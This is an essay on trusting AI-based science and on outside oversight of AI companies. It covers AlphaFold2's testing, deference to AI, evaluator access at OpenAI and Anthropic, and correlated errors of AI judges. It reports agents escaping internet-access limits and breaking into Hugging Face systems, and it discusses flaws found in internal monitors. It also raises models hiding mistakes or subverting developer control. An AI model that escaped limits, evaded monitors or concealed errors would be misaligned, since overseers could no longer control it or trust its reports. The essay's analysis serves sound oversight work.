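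Koskinen's *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023) argues that existing accounts of how scientists depend on one another don't satisfactorily cover AI. Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance. A climber who relies on a rope is disappointed if it snaps, but only a person can betray her trust. On a widely held view, science needs trust in this stronger sense, because researchers can't repeat all of their colleagues' work and must count on them to do it honestly. On the same view, a biologist who doesn't understand her microscope trusts the people who built it, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers.

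Koskinen argues that many AI models break this arrangement, because their calculations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow, including their developers. In 2018, for instance, researchers designed a small printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster, and it wasn't entirely clear why it worked. A model's calculations may also involve value judgments, such as which kind of mistake to risk, and no accountable person knows enough about how the model works to take full responsibility for those judgments. Tests can show that the model is reliable, but in Koskinen's view they don't make anyone able to take that responsibility.

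Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen's argument asks too much. Parents take responsibility for a three-year-old without understanding everything that goes on in the child's brain. Scientists can't fully observe how their own minds reach a conclusion, but their colleagues trust them because training, reporting rules and attempts to reproduce results keep them in check. Developers can monitor and test their models in similar ways, and independent auditors can check the developers. Peters adds that simple, transparent models sometimes do just as well as opaque ones. He also worries that companies could use Koskinen's argument as an excuse, claiming that nobody can be responsible for what nobody understands.

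The comparison with children shows less than Peters suggests, because it tells us who should pay when a child breaks a window but not whether to believe what the child says. A company could accept full liability for the registry system and still not know whether the system's report on the drug is correct. Peters's point about outside checks is much stronger, though he acknowledges that the checks on AI developers may not yet be as thorough as those on scientists.

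Ortmann, in *Of opaque oracles*, uses AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample to Koskinen. He argues that people can rely on it without understanding all of its inner workings, as long as trustworthy researchers have shown by experiment that it is reliable for the task at hand. People still have to trust the testers, but they don't need to trust someone who understands the model. The ministry can therefore ask who tested the registry system and what they tested it against.

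### How scientists tested AlphaFold2

A protein is a chain of small building blocks that folds into a particular shape. Working out the shape in a laboratory can be slow and expensive. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the sequence of blocks. It was trained on structures from a public data bank that laboratories have been adding to since the early 1970s.

Testing the program on structures from that data bank would have shown little, since it might have memorised them. Its developers instead entered it in CASP, a regular competition for predicting protein structures. The organisers use proteins whose structures laboratories have recently worked out but not yet made public, and assessors compare each team's predictions with the laboratory results.

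The main score runs from 0 to 100. For each protein, the assessors calculate the percentage of blocks that the program placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms of the correct position (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre), then average the four percentages. If the percentages were 75, 90, 97 and 100, the score would be 90.5. Researchers regarded a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy, and AlphaFold2 was the first program to reach it. Even the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog that sharply criticises the larger claims about AlphaFold2, accepts this.

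The competition passes all three tests of independence. Outside laboratories supplied the answers, the organisers chose the proteins and the scoring method, and the assessors compared the predictions with the answers. If the program had been bad at predicting new structures, the assessors would have found out without understanding how it worked.

The same can't be said of each prediction that people now use. AlphaFold2 has predicted about 215 million structures, while laboratories had determined only about 194,000 in roughly five decades. That is over 1,000 predictions for every laboratory structure, and nobody will test most of them. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) asks whether such predictions count as scientific knowledge and sets out three claims that can't all be true:

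1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
2. Predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established scientific principles.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque.

The paper keeps the first two and gives up the third, because it holds that a scientific community can know things that no individual in it does. Song (2026) also looks to the community, arguing that AlphaFold's predictions are reliable because of how they connect with other scientific work. This seems right but incomplete. A laboratory that designs an experiment around a wrong structure has a fair chance of noticing the error, and other researchers can then learn of it.

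Drug safety has no equally good source of answers, but the ministry could copy part of the competition. Hospitals could withhold the latest liver results of 2,000 patients from the registry, ask the system to predict them, and compare its predictions with the results. This would test whether the system can tell which patients have liver failure, but not whether it can tell which cases the drug caused, because no laboratory has that answer to check against.

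In such a field, people may be able to test only whether the system agrees with experts, including when the experts are wrong.

### When to defer to an AI system

Even if an AI system has a good, independently tested record, a doctor still has to decide how much weight to give its answers. Preemptionism is the view that she should replace her own reasons with the system's answer. If the system is right 95% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, mixing in her own opinion seems likely to make the result less accurate.

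Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this. He worries that users will assume the system has already considered everything they know, and that doctors who always defer will lose the skill to notice its mistakes. On his account, the system's answer is a strong reason but only one among others. The doctor should normally defer, but should hold back or think again if:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself
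- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees
- she has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

The figures above give some support to keeping the doctor's judgement in play. If she and the system make their mistakes independently on a yes-or-no question, they disagree in

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 23%

of cases. The system is right in about 83% of those, so she would still do better to follow it than to follow herself. But the disagreements also contain four-fifths of the system's mistakes. If she orders another test whenever they disagree, she can catch most of its errors. She loses this advantage if she reads the system's answer first and adopts it, because then they never disagree.

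Lange's conditions for deferring to an AI system are hard for ordinary users to apply. A patient rarely knows in which areas a system has proved reliable, and the company may decide how much to publish about its errors. If the registry system is dominant, there may be no comparably reliable authority to disagree with it. Lange accepts that few current systems would easily qualify for deference, though some medical-imaging tools come close after rigorous clinical testing. He also thinks it is rational to distrust a system that hasn't been shown to be reliable.

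Writers disagree about how far reliability alone justifies relying on AI. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, suggests that people could treat some opaque AI much as laypeople treat experts. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that opacity undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, even though medical AI is often very accurate. Some people also need to remain able to check what AI produces. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, points out that checking work at the frontier of research takes a very skilled person, even in mathematics.

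### From the registry to the patient

A claim usually passes through several institutions before it reaches the patient, and it can change on the way. Suppose the registry system reports that users of the drug and similar non-users had liver failure at the same rate, with a technical note that it left out one large hospital whose codes it couldn't match. In its summary, the company says there was no difference in liver failure. The ministry advises doctors that there is no evidence of harm to the liver. A newspaper reports that the drug is safe for the liver, and the patient takes it without worrying.

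Nobody in this chain lied, and each statement is close to the one before. But the company dropped the missing hospital, and the newspaper turned a lack of evidence into a finding of safety. Each link could have checked something:

| Link | What it can check | What it usually takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Records, logs and a rerun of the analysis | Why the model reached its conclusion |
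| Ministry | Samples of records and answers from hospitals | That the registry's data are complete |
| Journal | Whether the methods and figures make sense | The raw data |
| Press | Who paid for the work and what outside experts think | The analysis |
| Patient | What the ministry actually said and whether doctors disagree | Almost everything else |

Relying on several institutions helps only if each does its own checking. Suppose the company, ministry, journal and press would each catch 30% of the errors that reach them, independently of the others. About 24% of errors would get past all four. If only the company checks and the other three assume that its check was good enough, 70% get through, and the patient cannot tell this case from the first.

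Some of these links are already under strain. Lee describes a crisis in peer review capacity that has increased interest in automated tools. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite an estimate that AI generates about 9% of US news articles in whole or in part. They expect AI agents could increasingly act as scientists, journalists and archivists, and warn that human review of the agents' work could lapse. If the ministry, the journal and the newspaper all used the registry system to check its own claim, the patient would get that system's answer from all three.

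Warnings travel in the opposite direction, and they also get lost. A nurse who notices two odd cases may have to convince a hospital manager, the company, the ministry and finally an editor. If each of them passes on half of the correct warnings they receive, about 6% reach the public. This can happen without anyone acting badly, because most warnings are false alarms and somebody has to filter them. But people often filter warnings by who is giving them, like the SEC examiner who dismissed the warnings about Madoff.

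After an authority publishes an all-clear, people may report fewer problems. Suppose doctors would normally report half of the liver failures they see among users of a new drug, but only a tenth once the health ministry has called it safe. Ten liver failures would then produce one report instead of five. The ministry might take the low number of reports as confirmation that the drug is safe, even though its own advice had reduced reporting.

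The ministry could reduce both kinds of loss fairly easily by publishing the system's technical note alongside its advice and letting nurses report directly to the ministry instead of through the company.

### Trust and well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust, because some people and institutions don't deserve it. People place trust well when they trust those who are trustworthy and no one else, and for that they need evidence they can judge. Her argument applies to AI, where companies and governments often talk about increasing public trust.

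Suppose the registry system makes 100 claims, of which 90 are true. One patient believes them all and so has ten false beliefs. Another believes 80 of them, 78 of which are true. She misses 12 true claims but avoids eight of the ten false ones. A survey of how much each patient trusts the registry would show that the first trusts it more, but not whose trust was better placed.

People can also use a tool heavily while trusting it little. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's blog mentions a survey by Hill and Stein in which only 6% of structural biologists said they usually or always trust AlphaFold's results. This is a second-hand figure from a critic, so it deserves some caution. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that AlphaFold is bad. Structural biologists can treat a prediction as a useful guess and test it when it matters, and the blog reports that researchers are publishing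 more experimental structures than before.

A patient can't check the registry's claim herself. Her trust in the drug is well placed only if somebody between her and the registry has asked the large hospital how many of its patients had liver failure. She needs some way to find out whether anyone asked, but she doesn't need to understand the answer in detail.

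## What outsiders are allowed to check at AI companies

People who rely on an AI model need someone outside the company that built it to check the company's claims about it. Only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and the companies decide most of what those organisations can see.

### Figures that only the company can measure

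In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. The number matters because AI that helps build better AI could greatly speed up progress. But the number fails all three tests of independence. The evidence is in Anthropic's own records, Anthropic decided what counts as leading, and its own models did the rating, as the company acknowledged.

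Outsiders can still work out a little about the raters' mistakes. Suppose the raters wrongly credit Claude with 10% of the work that people led, and overlook 10% of the work that Claude led. A true share of 20% would then come out as

0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 26%

But raters that careless would have reported at least 10% in February too, even if Claude had led nothing. So if Anthropic used the same raters for both months, work wrongly credited to Claude made up less than 1% of the February total. The August figure may still be too high, because borderline projects are probably much more common now that Claude does more of the work. To find out, people outside the company would have to rate a random sample of the August projects.

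*AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time as a measure of its progress, and suggested using the figures to help pace AI development. A base model is one that has not yet had its later training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. Outsiders generally can't run OpenAI's base models, so they can't repeat the measurement.

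Safety claims can be hard for outsiders to confirm. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and that outside testing it had organised confirmed the fix. The UK's AI Security Institute could not run the tests it needed to verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute has the skill to run these tests but lacked the necessary access.

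### One model, two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI model has to find its way through unfamiliar environments. In September the foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores differ because of the harness, the software around a model that controls things like how much the model retains from earlier steps. The foundation got the lower score with the standard harness it uses to compare models from different companies. It got the higher score with a harness that included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory.

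This is much better evidence than a company's own measurement, because the foundation keeps the test, runs it and publishes both results. It still doesn't give a single measure of how capable the model is. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI argues that a standardised harness may be right for comparing systems but can understate what a model can do if the harness lacks features that help with the task. The argument serves OpenAI's interests, but it is correct. Someone choosing between two companies' models should use the 62.7%, while someone worried about what Astra can do with its maker's best tools should look at the 99.9%. If OpenAI had run the test alone and published only the 99.9%, readers would not have known that 37 points depended on the set-up.

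### Six days inside OpenAI

Outsiders can learn little from a test score about what AI agents do inside the company that builds them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally got past limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three researchers investigate the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI.

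OpenAI and the researchers had planned on two days at the company. Reuters reports that the investigation took six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they would have relied on an incomplete record.

They also had more material than three people could read carefully. METR counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have about seven seconds for each item, if they did nothing else. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, who wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident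 or hard to understand, and often left out key details.

Researchers can correct an AI agent's misreadings more easily than its omissions. They can open a message the agent cites and see that it was misread, but they have no reason to open one the agent left out. Suppose 100 of the 70,000 items matter and the agents find 70 of them. The researchers can confirm all 70 and still not know about the other 30. If they read 1,000 of the remaining items at random, which would take about 17 hours at a minute each, they would have only about a 35% chance of finding any of the 30. The investigators' positive findings are therefore more trustworthy than any conclusion that something didn't happen.

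*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that the investigators could not query the model or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They could read what the agents had written, but they couldn't test an explanation of the model's behaviour by putting it back in the same situation with one detail changed.

OpenAI removed some nonpublic information from the published report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they admitted that they had worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they wrote and edited the report. Evaluators who need a company's permission for future investigations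 have a reason to go easy on it, even if nobody at the company asks them to.

### From testing models to working in the building

Most outside evaluators have only tested nearly finished models through an external interface, often in a hurry. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess Astra before its release but got four. According to NPR, several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard that says at least 20 are often necessary.

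Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, however long the tests ran, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company. For instance, its monitoring software might not cover all of its agents, or its staff might ignore the warnings. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who train them, wants embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with access to its models, staff or records.

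METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the exercise uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to do something similar at OpenAI, and they also found new weaknesses. Even a very small team with inside access can therefore be useful for finding flaws.

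The public learned much less than the companies did. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report on the summer exercise, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to reveal those redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. METR had accepted somewhat similar terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved which nonpublic information it could disclose.

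In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them access similar to an employee's, and the company agreed they should have editorial independence.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic replied that the account didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole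 reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Both companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. People in the talks discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues take the worry seriously, since someone who works in the building will see sensitive things by accident. They also point out that a company can protect its secrets better by letting outsiders use them on its premises than by sending the secrets elsewhere.

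The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a company trains its model with an unusual reward system that happens to teach the model to hide its mistakes. An evaluator can't fully explain the fault without describing the rewards, which the company has a real commercial reason to keep secret. A rule that the company may redact only trade secrets would not settle whether to redact that description.

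### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of AI models). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of each organization's agreement, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's announcement at length.

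| Assessor | Models and records | Choice of staff to interview | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | Undefined "agreed access" | METR can publish its findings |
| Apollo (six people, four months) | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | OpenAI chooses, and Apollo can suggest names | Apollo writes two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect |
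| Transluce (six weeks) | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected safety tests, transcripts and documents | OpenAI approves them in advance | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Undefined "deep access" | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

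Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, notes in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

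The choice of employees could affect the result as much as the choice of records. An engineer who has spent months complaining about a faulty monitor would be useful to an assessor, but the company might choose someone else for the interview. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds other evidence, such as a log showing that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but OpenAI might have refused only because the employee was mistaken.

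OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because the data could look bad. The promise is sensible, but Apollo would have trouble catching a breach because it would have to judge OpenAI's reason for withholding a file it can't read.

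The most valuable term that Apollo and Transluce obtained is probably the right to describe these limits in public. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It is not allowed to publish results on internal-only models, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face included such models. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will, however, receive the complete findings.

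According to thezvi, no assessor under the four agreements is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. Three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, and whom OpenAI recently dismissed, argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. By thezvi's account, OpenAI's ostensible reason for dismissing them was that they had shared information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

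Evaluators can also have ties to the companies. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies either, but says its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Anthropic chose Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that such overlaps are hard to avoid because anyone with enough expertise has probably come into contact with the companies. I find the commercial ties more worrying than the personal ones, since a consulting firm can lose a contract over an unwelcome report.

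### The December dispute

The first public quarrel came within three weeks. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access on offer and was trying to influence talks that were still going on. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports both positions. Chen said that the evaluators had OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with its transcripts and monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.)

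Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how much Apollo is missing. But they can compare the access that Chen described with the four claims Apollo is supposed to assess:

1. Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not provoke them to attempt it.
3. They have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
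4. If they reasoned about it, people could detect that reasoning.

Records of one reinforcement learning run are mostly relevant to the first claim, and even for that claim they don't cover other runs or stages. Checking the third claim requires records of how OpenAI uses its models every day. The third claim is also that something never happened, so a single attempt would disprove it, and a random sample of tasks could easily miss that attempt. If OpenAI chose which tasks Apollo could read, the sample would not even be random.

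Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That would be disappointing, but much better than a report that called the models safe based on a single run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in September, had warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or nobody acts on their findings. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible assessment.

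EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic will put off its next big pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January 2027. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that makes such a promise is waiting or has quietly started. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could one day check these commitments, which would require access to records of how the company uses its computers.

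### What the law adds

So far, AI companies have given evaluators access voluntarily. In late September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page accord that includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that only legal mandates would change this.

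The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include large language models. The Commission can demand documents from a company, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore decide what to check and who checks it, although the company still supplies the model. The Act protects trade secrets, so the public may not learn everything the Commission finds.

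A separate EU code of practice commits its signatories to having qualified outside evaluators test their models. Signing is voluntary, and NPR notes that the Act itself recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it.

From 2028, Illinois law SB 315 will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. This is close to the question that OpenAI's November agreements leave out. But the company picks the auditor, and the audit's value depends heavily on what the company promised. If the registry's operator had promised only to review complaints once a year, an auditor could confirm that it had done so without learning anything about livers.

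AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would create a public registry where AI auditors would enrol and people could report auditor misconduct. The registry could make bad auditors easier to avoid, but it would not give good ones access to companies. California has also sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit is a slow way to check such a claim, but a court can order a company to hand over records that no pilot agreement covers.

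Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests and then asks the company for the data. The company can object only that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. OpenAI may give Apollo much the same reasons for objecting, but OpenAI itself decides whether those objections are valid.

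Researchers have been slow to gain access to platform data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but the detailed rules on access to nonpublic data took effect only in October 2025. That month the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get even public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such research. Article 40 applies to an AI company only if it runs a service that counts as a very large platform or search engine. Because the article concerns the risks a service poses to society, it would be poorly suited to obtaining training records.

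Charnock and colleagues list industries in which outside inspectors already work on site, including banking, meat production and nuclear power. The American rule for nuclear plants is close to what Altman promised. It entitles the government's resident inspectors to the same access as regular plant employees and requires the plant to give them a free office.

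## Keeping checks independent when one system dominates

Inspectors who work inside a company can still depend on the AI system they are inspecting. Suppose the health ministry gets full access to the registry's operator, but its inspectors use the registry system to search the records and summarise what they find. A mistake in the system could pass into their report. To avoid this, the ministry needs checkers who don't share the system's errors and are skilled enough to recognise them, as well as records that the system can't change.

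### What ten checkers are worth

The ministry could ask ten other AI models whether the blood-pressure drug caused each patient's illness, and go with the majority. This helps much less if the models have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to be wrong about the same patients. Statisticians use a simple formula to estimate how many independent checkers a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

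Here n is the number of checkers and r is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0, and if the checkers are always wrong about the same cases, r is 1. Ten checkers with r = 0.5 are worth

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 / 5.5 ≈ 1.8

Averaging the judgments of several checkers reduces noise, but less so when their errors are correlated. If each checker's error has variance v, the average of m independent checkers has variance v/m. If the errors of any two checkers have correlation r, the average of n checkers has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of independent checkers, m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). This number can't exceed 1/r, so extra checkers soon add little. With r = 0.5, even a thousand checkers reduce noise slightly less than two independent ones would.

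Language models share errors more often than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend, and also found that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

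In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that the majority vote of nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

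All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs and were wrong about 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have made unanimous mistakes only about 0.02% of the time. Some of the "mistakes" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity explains little of the correlation. On the pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent judges.

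Buying models from different companies may not help much. In Kohli's panel, models from different developers were almost as correlated as models from the same one, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, found a bigger difference, with correlations averaging 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judges, some of which were the same model with a different prompt, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 AI judges. At those correlations, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only between 1.4 and two independent judges.

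A panel can still be better than its members, as in *SynthAVE*, where the panel beat every individual judge. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone reached 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the ministry would need another way to tell which one.

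A better way to choose models may be to measure how differently they write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a compression program to look for shared patterns in the text of 38 models and compared the models' errors on ten separate tests. Pairs of models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would produce, but this excess was about half as large for the most different pairs as for the most similar ones. Comparing the meaning of the models' answers didn't predict this agreement. Tieman and Markou haven't yet shown that a panel chosen with their method gives better verdicts.

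People seem to be more independent of one another than models are. By Kohli's rough estimate, ten human annotators are worth between four and six independent ones. The ministry would therefore probably gain more by adding a few doctors to its panel than more models, as long as the doctors decide before they see the models' answers.

Disagreement between models also helps flag errors. Kohli's panel got about 280 of the 1,000 pairs wrong, and the models disagreed on about 250 of those. People could correct most of the panel's errors by rechecking all 681 pairs on which the models disagreed, but they would redo two-thirds of the work and still miss the 29 unanimous mistakes.

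### Who will still know how to check?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that people who can recognise an AI system's mistakes will become scarce just when society needs them most. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. In the paper's model, computing power keeps making AI output cheaper, but the cost of checking it falls much more slowly because people have limited time and some mistakes take years to show. Suppose people now check everything, output doubles every year, and their capacity to check it grows by 10% a year. After five years they could check only about 5% of the output.

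Automation also removes the routine work through which beginners become experts. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop" and describe it with an equation:

yearly change in expertise = δ × E^γ × (W + σS)^(1 − γ) − d × X

Here X is the existing stock of expertise, and a fraction d of it disappears each year. E is time spent in education, W on real work, and S on simulated practice. The number σ, between 0 and 1, is the value of an hour of simulation compared with an hour of work, and γ is the weight of theory compared with practice. The constant δ only sets the scale. Education can't fully replace practice, because the model multiplies the two.

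Suppose theory and practice matter equally, so γ is 1/2, and automation removes three-quarters of the real work. Expertise eventually falls to the square root of 1/4, or half its old level. But if 5% of expertise disappears each year and new learning replaces part of it, the loss after ten years is only about 20%. The ministry might not notice the problem until many of the people who could train new checkers had retired. If trainees also spent half of the original working hours on simulated cases, and learned half as much per hour from them as from real work, expertise would settle at about 71% of its old level.

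Experts may also speed up their own replacement. Whenever a doctor corrects the registry system's diagnosis, the operator can use her correction to train the next version. Catalini and colleagues think most experts will accept this, because if one refuses the paid work, another will take it.

Some evidence suggests that the entry-level jobs are disappearing. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* reports that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by around 16%, a figure from research that Catalini and colleagues cite. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen puts employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. These figures show that fewer young people are getting practice, but they don't measure whether anyone has become worse at checking.

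A study of colonoscopies in Poland comes closer to measuring skill. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that doctors at four centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before the centres introduced an AI tool and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed. The doctors were also experienced, so the study offers little evidence about beginners who never learn to work without AI.

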